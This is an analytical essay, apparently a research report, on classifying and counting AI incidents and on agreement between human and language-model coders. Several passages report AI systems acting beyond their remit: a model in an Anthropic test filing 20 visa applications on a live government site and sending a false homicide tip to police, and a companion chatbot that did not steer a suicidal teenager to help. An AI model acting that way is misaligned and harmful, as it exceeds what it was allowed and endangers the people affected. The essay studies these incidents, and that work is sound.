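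Several proposals would change companies' incentives to report. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly, and independent investigations of the most serious cases. Arnold and Llerena suggest allowing companies to combine and anonymise some reports. The task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. A careless company could gain protection just by reporting promptly, so a safe harbour should cover the act of reporting and leave victims free to claim for the harm itself. New York plans to accept reports from the public, which gives companies less reason to expect that an incident they don't report will stay hidden.

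### Whose harm gets counted

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) make the more basic argument that taxonomies are never neutral, because institutions with their own incentives build them, and the categories shape which harms people notice and who has to answer for them. If people treat risk as a property of a model, the developer's engineers become the natural people to manage it, and questions about rights and compensation get less attention. Their example is again the Hugging Face breach, where press coverage featured a "rogue" agent, although an independent investigation described several human decisions that had contributed.

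The forms and scales provide evidence for this. The Commission's template mainly covers harm to users, but the victims in the incidents Li and colleagues studied were usually non-users, such as the subjects of deepfakes. Gomez and colleagues tested their own scheme on ten incidents. In one, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. The incident was not rated "severe" in any category, because the scale did not describe lost dignity or psychological distress well and had no way to combine several moderate harms.

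One reply is that every classification leaves something out, and that without a classification nobody could show that a group was missing. Domino and Weedon partly accept this, since they say a causal taxonomy may help people find places to intervene. Another reply is that the law can include rights, as the EU's definition of a serious incident does. But Gomez and colleagues point out that before the rights clause could work as a trigger, someone would have to list all the relevant obligations and decide what a breach of each looks like in a developer's data.

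The criticism also applies to the three tests. A regulator who kept only the dimensions that pass all three would drop the affected-party dimension, because knowing who was hurt doesn't identify who should act. But it does identify who is owed an explanation, compensation or a say in the remedy, which is reason enough to keep the dimension. The Knight essay recommends that companies bring in outside experts when deciding where and how to reduce risks. The same people could help write the list of harms, since a deepfake victim is more likely than an engineer to notice that the list omits what happened to her.

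## Assigning four real incidents

People who code incidents seldom see the logs and staff records that could settle a disputed value. They usually have to fill in every dimension from a short account that someone else wrote for another purpose. Each of the following four incidents shows a different weakness of this method.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,331 reported incidents involving children and describes two of the four used here in detail. In one, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. In the other, a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. In the third incident, an Anthropic test, a model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government site. In the fourth, which Li and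 colleagues studied, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down.

Three of the four incidents could be labelled over-reliance, although the harms were a suicide, a wrongful detention and the loss of a pet. The chatbot death would get that label because Jiao and colleagues gave it the failure mode "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". They put the bag of chips incident under unreliable technology, but it could also fit Passi and Vorvoreanu's definition of over-reliance, because people acted on a wrong output. The dog's death would probably be over-reliance too, if the advice was wrong. The visa applications could be labelled either loss of control or misalignment. Hoefer thinks they look a lot like what US agencies call a control incident, which is a kind of loss of control. Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations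 and internal use* (2026), as alignment research, which suggests misalignment.

The eight dimensions separate these cases much better. A question mark in the table means the public accounts suggest a value but do not establish it.

| Dimension | Chatbot death | Bag of chips | Visa applications | Dog put down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting party | Deployer and user | Deployer | AI system acting unasked? | User |
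| Human intent to harm | No? | No | No | No? |
| Competence | Succeeded at something unwanted? | Failed at its task | Succeeded at something unwanted? | Unknown |
| Oversight | None in place? | Tried and failed? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Time course | Build-up (dependence), single event (death) | Single event | Single event, repeated | Single event |
| Affected party | User | Non-user | Non-user | User? |
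| Harm type | Physical, psychological? | Loss of liberty | None reported | Psychological? |
| Realisation | Harm occurred | Harm occurred | Near miss? | Unknown |

### A death with several causes

Jiao and colleagues allow only one primary failure mode for each incident. For the chatbot death, they also mention two contributing failures but leave both out of their counts: the service did not direct a user who showed signs of self-harm to crisis help, and it offered emotionally intimate conversation to a minor. Someone who used those counts to decide whether chatbots need better crisis procedures would miss the first failure, which is probably one of the easier ones to correct.

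The same difficulty arises with the acting party. The working set normally lists the user as the acting party for growing dependence, but listing only the user here would make a child solely responsible for his own death. The record should also name the deployer, because the company decided what to offer a fourteen-year-old and what should happen in a crisis.

The intent question needs an extra rule here. Coders should disregard the wishes of the person who was hurt, because the question concerns harm that one person does to another. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone at the company wanted the boy to die, so the likely value is "no".

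The chatbot seems to have succeeded at being a companion. Jiao and colleagues point out that a series of conversations can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. A coder who considers recognising a crisis part of a companion's task could reasonably choose "failed" instead. The oversight label, "none in place", is also uncertain because the account doesn't establish what the boy's family or the company's staff could see.

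For the type of harm, Jiao and colleagues record only the final outcome, loss of life, and treat the psychological decline before it as part of the failure. This makes the case look like a sudden event. It would be better to record the decline and the death as two harms, each with its own time course, so that the months of dependence stay visible. They also record a harm to the wider population, "damage to public health", which is hard to justify from one death without evidence that other users are in similar danger.

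The death is certain, but the chatbot's contribution isn't, because nobody can observe what would have happened to this boy without it. A coder therefore can't be sure that the chatbot meets the AI Incident Database's test for an implicated system. Jiao and colleagues claim only that their pairings of harms and failures show a documented association, not a causal mechanism.

### The nearest cause of a false alarm

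When several failures contribute to an incident, Jiao and colleagues record the one most directly implicated in the harm. For the bag of chips incident, they chose the detector's poor reliability. But they also describe the detector's mistake as ordinary and attribute the severity to the procedure for escalating an alert. So although they count the incident as a technical fault, their recommendation is about how schools assess such systems before using them.

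The detector's mistake was the step that most obviously involved AI, but it wasn't the nearest cause in time. Somebody had to pass the alert on, and officers had to respond to it, before anyone handcuffed the student.

An analyst could instead look for the decisive cause, the one whose removal would most reliably have prevented the harm. Suppose the cameras assess 10,000 objects a day and the detector raises a false alarm for one in 100,000. If every alarm goes straight to the police, they will respond to a false one about every 10 days. A detector with a tenth as many false alarms would extend this to about 100 days. If the school kept the original detector but had a person check each image and catch 99% of the false alarms, the police would respond to a false one about every 1,000 days, so the missing check is the decisive cause under these invented figures.

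The published accounts disagree about whether the school had such a check. Jiao and colleagues report that no human confirmed the alert before the armed response. But the school's principal wrote in a letter to families, quoted in news reports at the time, that security staff had reviewed and cancelled the alert. The principal, apparently unaware of the cancellation, still reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. If the letter is right, the value for oversight is "tried and failed", not "none in place", and the remedy is to make sure that a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert, rather than to add a reviewer.

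The other values are easier to assign. The detector failed at its task, and the school, as deployer, took the step that brought in the police. Nobody appears to have wanted to hurt the student, who was not a user of the system. The harm was loss of liberty, because the student had no bodily injury. The event was also a near miss for physical injury, because armed officers had been told they might be facing someone with a gun. Coders can record both the harm and the near miss only if they answer the realisation question separately for each type of harm.

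Across their collection, Jiao and colleagues found harm more often alongside misuse and failures of deployment and governance than alongside defects in the model. If many other incidents resemble this one, their rule understates that result by attributing some institutional failures to the technology.

### Whose intent was behind the visa applications?

The White House task force described Anthropic's incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Fraud normally involves deliberate deception, so this phrase implies a motive, either the model's or the company's. Anthropic called the incidents "unintended model actions", which describes only the company's intent.

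Neither phrase shows whether the model mistook the real form for the practice one or recognised the difference and continued anyway, and an outside coder has no way to find out. The working set avoids this problem because the coder only has to decide whether a person wanted the harm. Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic wanted the applications submitted, so the answer is "no".

The acting party is less certain. Nobody asked the model to use the live site, which suggests "AI system acting unasked". But somebody did ask it to complete a form, and a system that does an assigned task badly doesn't count as acting unasked. If the model was doing its assigned task badly, the acting party is the developer that set up the test, and the value for competence also changes from "succeeded at something unwanted" to "failed at its task".

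Anthropic didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so a coder who read only the company's account couldn't identify the affected party. The name comes from a State Department official, who told Curi and colleagues that the department had processed none of the applications and that the model hadn't compromised any of the department's systems.

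This leaves harm type and realisation in doubt. The task force demanded help for "any harmed Americans", but didn't identify any. Anthropic reported "minimal real-world impact" across all the cases it described, but staff may still have spent time on the applications. "Near miss" is the most plausible value if the applications could have delayed real applicants or created false records. But the AI Incident Database counts an event as a near miss only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. The official's account doesn't explain whether a reviewer rejected the applications or incomplete forms simply go no further.

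Oversight is unknown for a similar reason. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, months after the first application. The delay shows that nobody intervened in time, but not whether anyone was monitoring the test while it ran.

### The dog and the worst case

Li and colleagues describe the fourth incident in one sentence that omits the most important fact, the dog's condition. The chatbot's advice may have been sound if the dog was in pain and close to death, but if the dog could have recovered, the advice was probably wrong and the owner lost a pet unnecessarily. Competence, harm type and realisation all depend on the dog's condition. Oversight depends on whether a vet examined the dog and had a chance to disagree.

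The user made the decision, and nothing suggests that anyone wanted to cause harm. The affected party is hard to record because Li and colleagues define harm as an outcome that negatively affects people and their interests, so the dog's death counts as harm only through its effect on the owner. The working set has the same gap, since all its affected parties are people or organisations. A database that covered veterinary or farming software would need a value for animals.

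Li and colleagues coded the worst case when facts were missing, and there are reasonable arguments for this rule. Two coders who follow it will at least fill gaps in the same direction. Leaving out every unclear case would also favour harms that journalists can easily confirm, such as financial losses, over distress that nobody reported. Someone deciding which risks to investigate may prefer a false alarm to a missed harm.

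The rule can greatly increase totals, though. In the AI Incident Database's sample of 100 incidents, it would count the 44 unclear cases as harms and raise the total from 41 to 85. If the database's analysts were right about the clear cases, the true number is between those figures. Readers can't calculate such a range for the incidents Li and colleagues studied, because the coding doesn't mark which harms were assumed.

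The rule also makes poorly documented incidents look worse than well-documented ones. If a journalist had called the vet and learned that the dog was dying, the coders would have had less reason to assume serious harm. Without that call, the case counts as one in which the user suffered significantly. Regions and industries with little press coverage could therefore appear more dangerous per incident only because coders had to fill in more of the details.

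A second rule also favours large possible harms to society over smaller, confirmed harms to individuals. If an incident involved more than two types of harm, Li and colleagues kept the two most severe, judging severity by the scale of the affected group and the magnitude of the possible harm.

When a company trains an image generator on copyrighted art, it may infringe copyright now and devalue artists' work over many years. Li and colleagues deliberately avoided speculating about such long-term effects. They therefore assume the worst when details of a single event are missing but add nothing for a slow harm that may follow, which biases the totals towards sudden harms.

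### When an incident begins, and how often to count it

The visa case has at least four possible dates. According to Curi and colleagues, the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, and Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department in early October. A chart of incidents by month could put the case in any of those months. In another Anthropic incident, a model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police criticised the delay. A database needs separate fields for the event, its detection and its disclosure to show such a delay.

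Jiao and colleagues took their dates from the repositories that supplied the incidents. Two of the three repositories gave only a year, and one record gave a range of several years, so the researchers compared incidents by year. A year is precise enough for the bag-of-chips incident. For the chatbot death, a single year could leave out the start of the relationship, because months of conversations can begin in one year and end in the next.

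An incident can also continue after the AI system's activity ends. Jiao and colleagues describe a 2023 case in Almendralejo, Spain, where students used an app to create fake nude images of female classmates, which then circulated in messaging groups. The app's activity ended once it had generated the images, but the girls could suffer further harm each time somebody shared one. The incident's end date depends on whether the analyst records the system's activity or the harm.

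Repetition creates a bigger counting problem. The 20 visa applications could be one incident, because the same test setup may have produced them all, or two, one in May and one in August, or 20. A count of 20 shows how often the model took the action. A count of one is more useful to an engineer counting faults to repair, but it is correct only if all the applications had the same cause, which the public accounts don't establish.

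How an analyst counts incidents can strongly affect the results from a small collection. If every visa application counted separately and each of the other three cases counted once, 87% of the 23 incidents would be visa applications. Someone could then conclude that AI agents mainly threaten government websites. Counting the visa case once would avoid this, but a model that submitted one form would then look the same as a model that submitted 1,000.

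Researchers often inherit this choice from their sources. Jiao and colleagues took 1,143 of their 1,331 incidents, or 86%, from the OECD's monitor, so the monitor's way of grouping news stories largely determined what counted as one incident. They removed duplicates but warn that incidents on the same platform still aren't independent. Fifty reports about one companion app may all result from the same design decision. The reports would then be good evidence that the decision hurt many people, but not that companion apps in general have the same flaw.

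A better record would list these quantities separately. The entry for the visa case would show one suspected cause, 20 submissions and one affected department. Database users could then count whichever they needed, and would be less likely to compare one researcher's count of causes with another's count of submissions.

### Harms with no event to report

Some harms never produce an incident to count. AIAAIC, one of the databases Li and colleagues used, requires an incident to be "sudden". Jiao and colleagues use a slightly wider definition, "a discrete event or episode", but the episode still has to become public. A gradual loss of critical thinking doesn't happen on a particular date, and usually nobody would report it.

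This may distort conclusions about who is harmed. Li and colleagues found that their incidents mostly hurt non-users, but they also suggest that some slow harms, including addiction, isolation and weaker critical thinking, may fall largely on users. Their main result is therefore about harms that occur as distinct events, and an account that included slow harms could show a different balance between users and non-users.

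The chatbot case entered the records because a boy died. Another teenager could have similar conversations for as long, gradually withdraw from friends and never appear in any database. Researchers can't use a collection of deaths and lawsuits to estimate what proportion of heavy users come to harm, because it leaves out nearly everyone who used the same service without a reportable outcome. They would need surveys or usage data from all kinds of users.

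Keeping a second kind of record would be more practical than widening the definition of an incident. This record would describe a group of people over a period and wouldn't require an event. Under a wider definition, an editor would still need some way to decide when a slow change had become an entry, and whether a million slightly lonelier users were one case or a million. The Polish colonoscopy study could supply a record of the second kind, giving the doctors' detection rates before and after their centres introduced AI.

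Most of the eight dimensions would still apply to that entry. The software worked, nobody wanted to harm patients, and any loss of skill built up over time. Realisation would be "unknown", because the study can't show that a doctor missed any particular patient's growth for this reason. The entry would also need a field for other explanations, such as the doctors' heavier workload. Editors should count these records separately from incidents when they publish totals, because a decline measured across hundreds of examinations isn't comparable to a single wrongful detention.

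### Recording several answers and how sure they are

The simplest repair is to let coders choose more than one value. Li and colleagues do this for failure modes, so in their scheme the bag-of-chips incident could count as both a technical failure and a failure of the people using the system. The totals then exceed the number of incidents, so every percentage needs a stated denominator. Coders may also select every cause that seems remotely relevant. A sensible limit would be to include a cause only if the harm probably wouldn't have happened without it, and to mark one as decisive only where the evidence supports that.

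Confidence marks distinguish guesses from established facts, which otherwise look the same in a table. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which Pittaras and McGregor developed for the AI Incident Database in 2022, classifies a system's goal, the technology it used and the technical failure behind the incident, and marks each answer as known or potential. The school detector's goal of finding weapons is known. The exact reason the software mistook a bag of chips for a gun could only be marked as potential, unless its developer published an analysis.

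With marks like these, an analyst can publish a range. Harm is known in two of the four incidents, the death and the detention, and potential in the dog case. If the visa case counts as a near miss, the number of harmful incidents is between two and three. The worst-case rule would give three without showing that one was assumed. Li and colleagues could have kept their rule and added a column for assumed harms. Jiao and colleagues did something close to this by attaching a worst-case flag to incidents whose reports couldn't confirm that harm had fully happened.

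The mark "potential" has no obvious threshold, so one coder may use it for a likely explanation and another for anything conceivable. Marking cases as known or potential also stops being useful if someone publishes only the combined total.

Coders need to be able to answer "unknown", because sometimes there isn't enough information to call a harm even "potential". Jiao and colleagues couldn't identify the type of harm to an individual child in 112 incidents, or 8.4% of the total. They left that category blank, excluded those incidents from its totals and kept them in the rest of the analysis. Leaving the category blank is better than guessing, but it gives percentages two possible denominators. A type of harm with 300 incidents would account for 22.5% of all 1,331 incidents, or 24.6% of the 1,219 with an identified individual harm.

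The researchers still recorded a harm to the wider population in 110 of those 112 incidents. Some of the reports may have described a whole platform without mentioning a particular child. Categories such as "damage to public health" may also be broad enough to fit almost any report, in which case it would have been more honest to record "unknown" more often.

It would also help to record why a value is unknown. In the dog case, an editor could ask the vet or the owner, who may know the missing fact. Anthropic probably holds records that would show whether anyone was monitoring the visa test, and a regulator could request them. But no investigation can establish for certain whether the boy would have lived if he had never used the chatbot. If an editor marks all three simply as "unknown", the next researcher can't tell which ones are worth pursuing.

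## How often people and models agree on a classification

A record shows only how one coder read the reports, even if it lists several answers with a confidence rating for each. To find out whether someone else would read them the same way, researchers ask two or more people to classify the same incidents separately and compare their answers. The simplest measure is the share of incidents on which the answers match, but it can make poor agreement look good.

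### Correcting for chance

Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and answer yes or no to whether each one hurt somebody. In both of these invented collections, they give the same answer 80 times:

| Collection | Both yes | Both no | Only the first coder says yes | Only the second coder says yes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Lopsided | 80 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −0.11 |

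Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders improve on chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the even collection, each coder answers yes half the time. Chance alone would therefore produce 50% agreement, with both coders answering yes in a quarter of cases and no in another quarter. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means the coders achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance.

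In the lopsided collection, each coder answers yes 90 times. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. Each coder judged that ten incidents hurt nobody, but no incident was in both sets of ten.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies how companies, courts and others responded to AI incidents. Two annotators applied 32 categories to 300 records. For "conflict of interest protections", they gave the same answer on 97% of the records, but kappa was only 0.17. One annotator chose the category for three records and the other for eight, and only one record was the same. Kappa can also be high for a rare category. Both annotators chose "environmental impact management" for the same ten records, so its kappa was 1.00. Because a few records can determine kappa when a category is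 rare, researchers should publish the counts as well.

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, which makes little sense for a scale of severity. Weighted kappa takes the distance between two ratings into account. In the quadratic version, a disagreement of one step counts as 1, two steps as 4 and three steps as 9:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

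Suppose two coders rate 100 incidents from 1 to 4, each uses every rating 25 times, and they agree on 80 incidents. Ordinary kappa is 0.73 no matter how far apart their ratings are on the other 20. Weighted kappa is 0.92 if those ratings are all one step apart, but 0.28 if in each case one coder chose 1 and the other chose 4.

Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Its advantage is that it works with any number of coders, with missing answers, and with ordered or unordered categories. For two coders who answer every question, it is usually close to kappa. In the invented collections it also comes to 0.60 and −0.11.

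Researchers don't agree on how high an agreement score needs to be. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement, but under Krippendorff's convention, scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. Researchers can therefore present a score of 0.70 as a good result or as a reason for caution, depending on which standard they use.

### Harms, causes and severity

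The best evidence on agreement about harms and causes comes from the 1,331 incidents involving children. Two coders classified the incidents independently, and Jiao and colleagues compared their answers on a random sample of 150 before the coders discussed them. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, so Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional. Kappa was 0.58 for the worst-case flag on incidents with unconfirmed harm.

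The coders had most trouble with two boundaries. One separates violations of contextual norms, such as Snap's chatbot discussing age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, from governance noncompliance, such as Amazon keeping children's voice recordings after their parents had asked it to delete them. A company that ignores what people expect around children may well break a rule too, so one report can support either label. This matters for the results because the two categories contain 625 incidents, or 47% of the collection.

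The other boundary, between improper and malicious use, depends on what the user intended. Asking about intent separately wouldn't resolve disagreements about intent, but it would keep them from affecting the rest of the classification.

Severity may be even harder to agree on. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Incident Tracker, 2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the raw reports of ten incidents. They rated the severity of ten types of harm in each incident and assigned each incident to one of the EU AI Act's risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. The reviewers also classified each incident's cause, domain and subdomain. These categories have no natural order, so the researchers measured exact matches instead.

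The low agreement on severity may partly reflect a lopsided set of ratings. Few incidents cause all ten types of harm, so most of the 100 ratings were probably at the bottom of the scale, and disagreements over the remaining few could have reduced kappa considerably. The ratings also came from only ten incidents, so a single confusing report could affect ten of them. The pilot is therefore good evidence that two informed people can disagree about severity, but a poor basis for estimating how often they do. The EU risk level had only ten ratings in total, so changing one classification moves the rate of exact matches by ten percentage points, and weighted kappa is even more sensitive.

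### One record, several labels

Annotators can have high average agreement and still disagree about many individual records. In the study of incident responses, the overall kappa between the two annotators was 0.76, but they chose exactly the same set of labels for only 81 of the 300 records (27%). Each record could have up to five of the 32 labels, and the annotators easily agreed on most of the labels that didn't apply. Kappa corrects for much of that easy agreement, but it still counts the shared labels in sets that almost match.

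Part of the disagreement was about how many labels to use. The second annotator assigned 1,265 labels, including 334 that the first left out. The first assigned 1,083, including 152 that the second left out. A clearer rule about when a minor response should get its own label might therefore help as much as better categories.

Agreement also varied by subject. Kappa was 0.91 for interventions by courts and law enforcement, 0.60 for denial and defensive actions, and 0.55 for assessments of societal impact. Recognising a lawsuit takes less interpretation than deciding whether a company's statement amounts to a denial.

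### Is it easier to agree on what happened than on why?

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tested a method for tracking particular harms over time. Three people judged whether incidents matched a question about injuries and property damage involving self-driving vehicles. Four people did the same for a question about chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it. An incident was a full match only if it involved both the right subject (such as a conversation between a chatbot and a US user) and the right event. The average kappa between pairs of people was 0.56 for the vehicle question and 0.68 for the chatbot question.

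When the researchers separated the event from the subject, people agreed more about the event. For vehicles, kappa was 0.80 for the event and 0.67 for the subject. For chatbots, it was 0.87 and 0.51. News reports may make it clear that a car crashed but omit how automated it was, or describe a conversation but omit where the user lived.

Together with the other studies, these results suggest that people agree more easily about concrete events:

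| Question | Measure | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Did courts or law enforcement get involved? | Kappa | 0.91 |
| Did a chatbot encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it? | Kappa | 0.87 |
| Did an incident with a self-driving vehicle cause injury or damage? | Kappa | 0.80 |
| What kind of harm was it? | Alpha | 0.73 |
| Which failure was most directly involved? | Alpha | 0.67 |
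| Did the coder have to assume a worst case? | Kappa | 0.58 |
| How severe was each type of harm? | Weighted kappa | 0.31 |

The order is plausible, but the numbers don't establish it, because the coders worked with different incidents, instructions and numbers of categories. Some read news reports, while those who classified responses read lists of actions that a language model had extracted. Two studies did ask the same coders about both harm and causes in the same cases. The MIT pilot covered only ten incidents and used weighted kappa for severity but exact matches for causes, so its results are hard to compare. In the study of children's incidents, the difference was 0.06, which could easily be chance in a sample of 150.

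Severity is also an exception to a simple contrast between "what" and "why" questions, because it concerns what happened but has the lowest score. A better distinction may be between facts that a report states and judgements that the coder has to make. Early spot checks of the MIT tracker's software support this. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated that the software's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. Such differences were more common for qualitative harms than for quantitative ones.

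The sample of 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database also fits this distinction. For every incident, its analysts recorded a definite answer on whether anyone had died, and they found deaths in 8. They recorded intent as unclear in 24. Reports usually mention a death, but readers often have to infer intent.

A fair test would have the same people classify both the causes and the visible events of a few hundred randomly chosen incidents, with a similar number of possible answers for each. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to expect more disagreement about causes than about visible events, but not to estimate the difference.

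### Language models as coders

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the project uses language models to classify 1,600 incidents, far more than two volunteers could read carefully. The 2026 pilot compared eight models with the answers that two human reviewers settled on after discussing their disagreements. On severity, domain and cause, several models agreed with those answers at least as closely as the reviewers agreed with each other. On the EU risk level, four of the eight had a negative weighted kappa, meaning they agreed with the answers less than would be expected by chance.

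The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations, especially where they disagreed with the human consensus, and suggest clearer instructions. Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy when the prompt included all five suggestions. But the researchers measured the improvement on the same ten incidents they had used to find the mistakes. Some of the clarifications may express the general rules better, and others may only fit those ten cases. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's plan to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks is the right remedy.

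The comparison with people also favours the models, because the human baseline is how often the two reviewers matched each other, while each model was compared with the answer they agreed on after discussion. Suppose two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will both be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they will match in 68%. If they always agree on the right answer after discussion, a model that is also right 80% of the time will match that answer in 80% of cases. The model would appear to beat the human baseline by 12 percentage points even though it is no more accurate than either reviewer.

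Other studies avoid this problem by comparing the model with each person separately. In the study of responses, GPT-5-mini still agreed more with each annotator (kappa of 0.84 and 0.88) than the two annotators agreed with each other (0.76). In the monitoring study, Claude 3.5 Haiku's average kappa with the human raters was 0.69 for vehicles and 0.81 for chatbots, both higher than the averages between the raters.

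The monitoring result is weaker than it looks because it comes from one model, one run and only a few pairs of raters. One person's answers matched the model's perfectly on full matches for chatbots, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect that the rater may have seen the model's labels. The model also agreed with people less than the overall score suggests on whether a vehicle incident had caused injury or damage. Its kappa with people on that question was only 0.51, compared with 0.80 among the people themselves.

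People and a model may agree on how to classify a statement that misreports its source. GPT-5-mini extracted the responses from each news article, and then both it and the annotators classified them. When Popchanovska and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, check 375 of the extracted statements against the articles, it judged 86.7% to be faithful. Most of the others had lost a qualification or an attribution, so that something a company reportedly did could be stated as fact. Because the annotators never saw the articles, their agreement with the model couldn't reveal such errors.

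Consistency is easier to measure. The MIT researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, repeating its classification 94% of the time on average, and Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, at 69%. Yet Haiku was among the three models that most clearly beat the human baseline on severity. A database that used Haiku might get good ratings overall, but many individual ratings might change each time the analysis was repeated. A model can also be consistent but wrong, as it would be if it blamed the developer for every incident.

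When classifications are added up into totals, the direction of the errors matters as much as their number. In the pilot, 43% of the errors on the EU risk level were too high and 57% were too low, so many would cancel out in an average. If a model usually attributed companies' failures to users, its errors would distort the totals no matter how many incidents it classified.

Counts can also be wrong when the classification is correct. In the monitoring study, a language model found 12 matching chatbot incidents from 2025 in the AI Incident Database and estimated that they contained between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all of these harms came from two entries that described a general pattern, one based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. In the OECD's monitor, the model found 77 matches for the same year. After the researchers removed duplicates and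 articles about general patterns, three individual cases remained.

Newer models are now available and will probably make fewer mistakes, but they can't recover facts that no journalist reported. For now, the best use of a model is to classify the whole collection while people check a random sample and do extra checks on the categories where people disagree.

### Perfect agreement, doubtful categories

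Reliability means that different coders give the same answer, while validity means that the answer captures what the category is supposed to capture. Suppose a codebook required coders to name the AI system as the acting party whenever a headline contained the word "rogue". Kappa would be close to 1, but the labels would reflect how headlines were worded instead of what caused the harm.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports the highest agreement. It sorts AI failures into six classes, such as model drift, infrastructure, and safety and compliance. Each class is meant to identify the layer of the system that failed, so that the right team can fix it. An engineer at Meta classified 20 of the failures using only their descriptions and the class definitions. All 20 classifications matched Bajaj's, for a kappa of 1.00.

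Perfect agreement on 20 incidents could still be partly luck. Two coders who normally agree on 86% of incidents would match on all 20 about 5% of the time, and their usual kappa would be about 0.82. Bajaj also cites a paper by the engineer on closely related failures, and discloses this. That doesn't make the answers wrong, but two specialists with similar ideas may agree where a journalist and a lawyer would not.

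The more serious doubt is whether a label reliably shows which layer failed. Two of the 20 incidents involved invented legal advice or citations. The engineer recognised that the mechanism was a model hallucination and the consequence was legal liability. Both coders classified the incidents by consequence, under safety and compliance. Their labels were consistent, but a team that looked only at incidents labelled as model failures would miss both hallucinations.

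The perfect score doesn't apply to the paper's main result either, that 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents (53%) were "silent", meaning that no alert revealed them. The engineer checked only the failure class, and Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. Five of the 19 are evaluation failures, which the paper treats as silent by definition because the faulty part is the one that should have detected the problem. Perfect agreement on which incidents belong in this class can't show whether its definition predetermined the result. Without the class, the figure is 14 of 31, or 45%.

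Bajaj also tested a keyword program, which put 49 of 50 incidents in the same class as Bajaj had. The keywords had been developed on those same incidents, 14 of which were composites Bajaj had constructed. Bajaj rightly describes this as a test of consistency and makes no claim about new cases.

The study of incident responses has a similar gap because it gave the annotators and the model only the names of the 32 categories, not their definitions. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement therefore shows how consistently people interpret the names, but not whether the labels follow the definitions.

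To test validity, researchers need evidence that the coders didn't have. For example, they could ask coders to classify the oversight in 50 incidents using early news reports, then compare the answers with the findings of later official investigations. If the coders had a kappa of 0.90 with each other but matched the investigators only half the time, they would have been consistently repeating the first journalists' assumptions.
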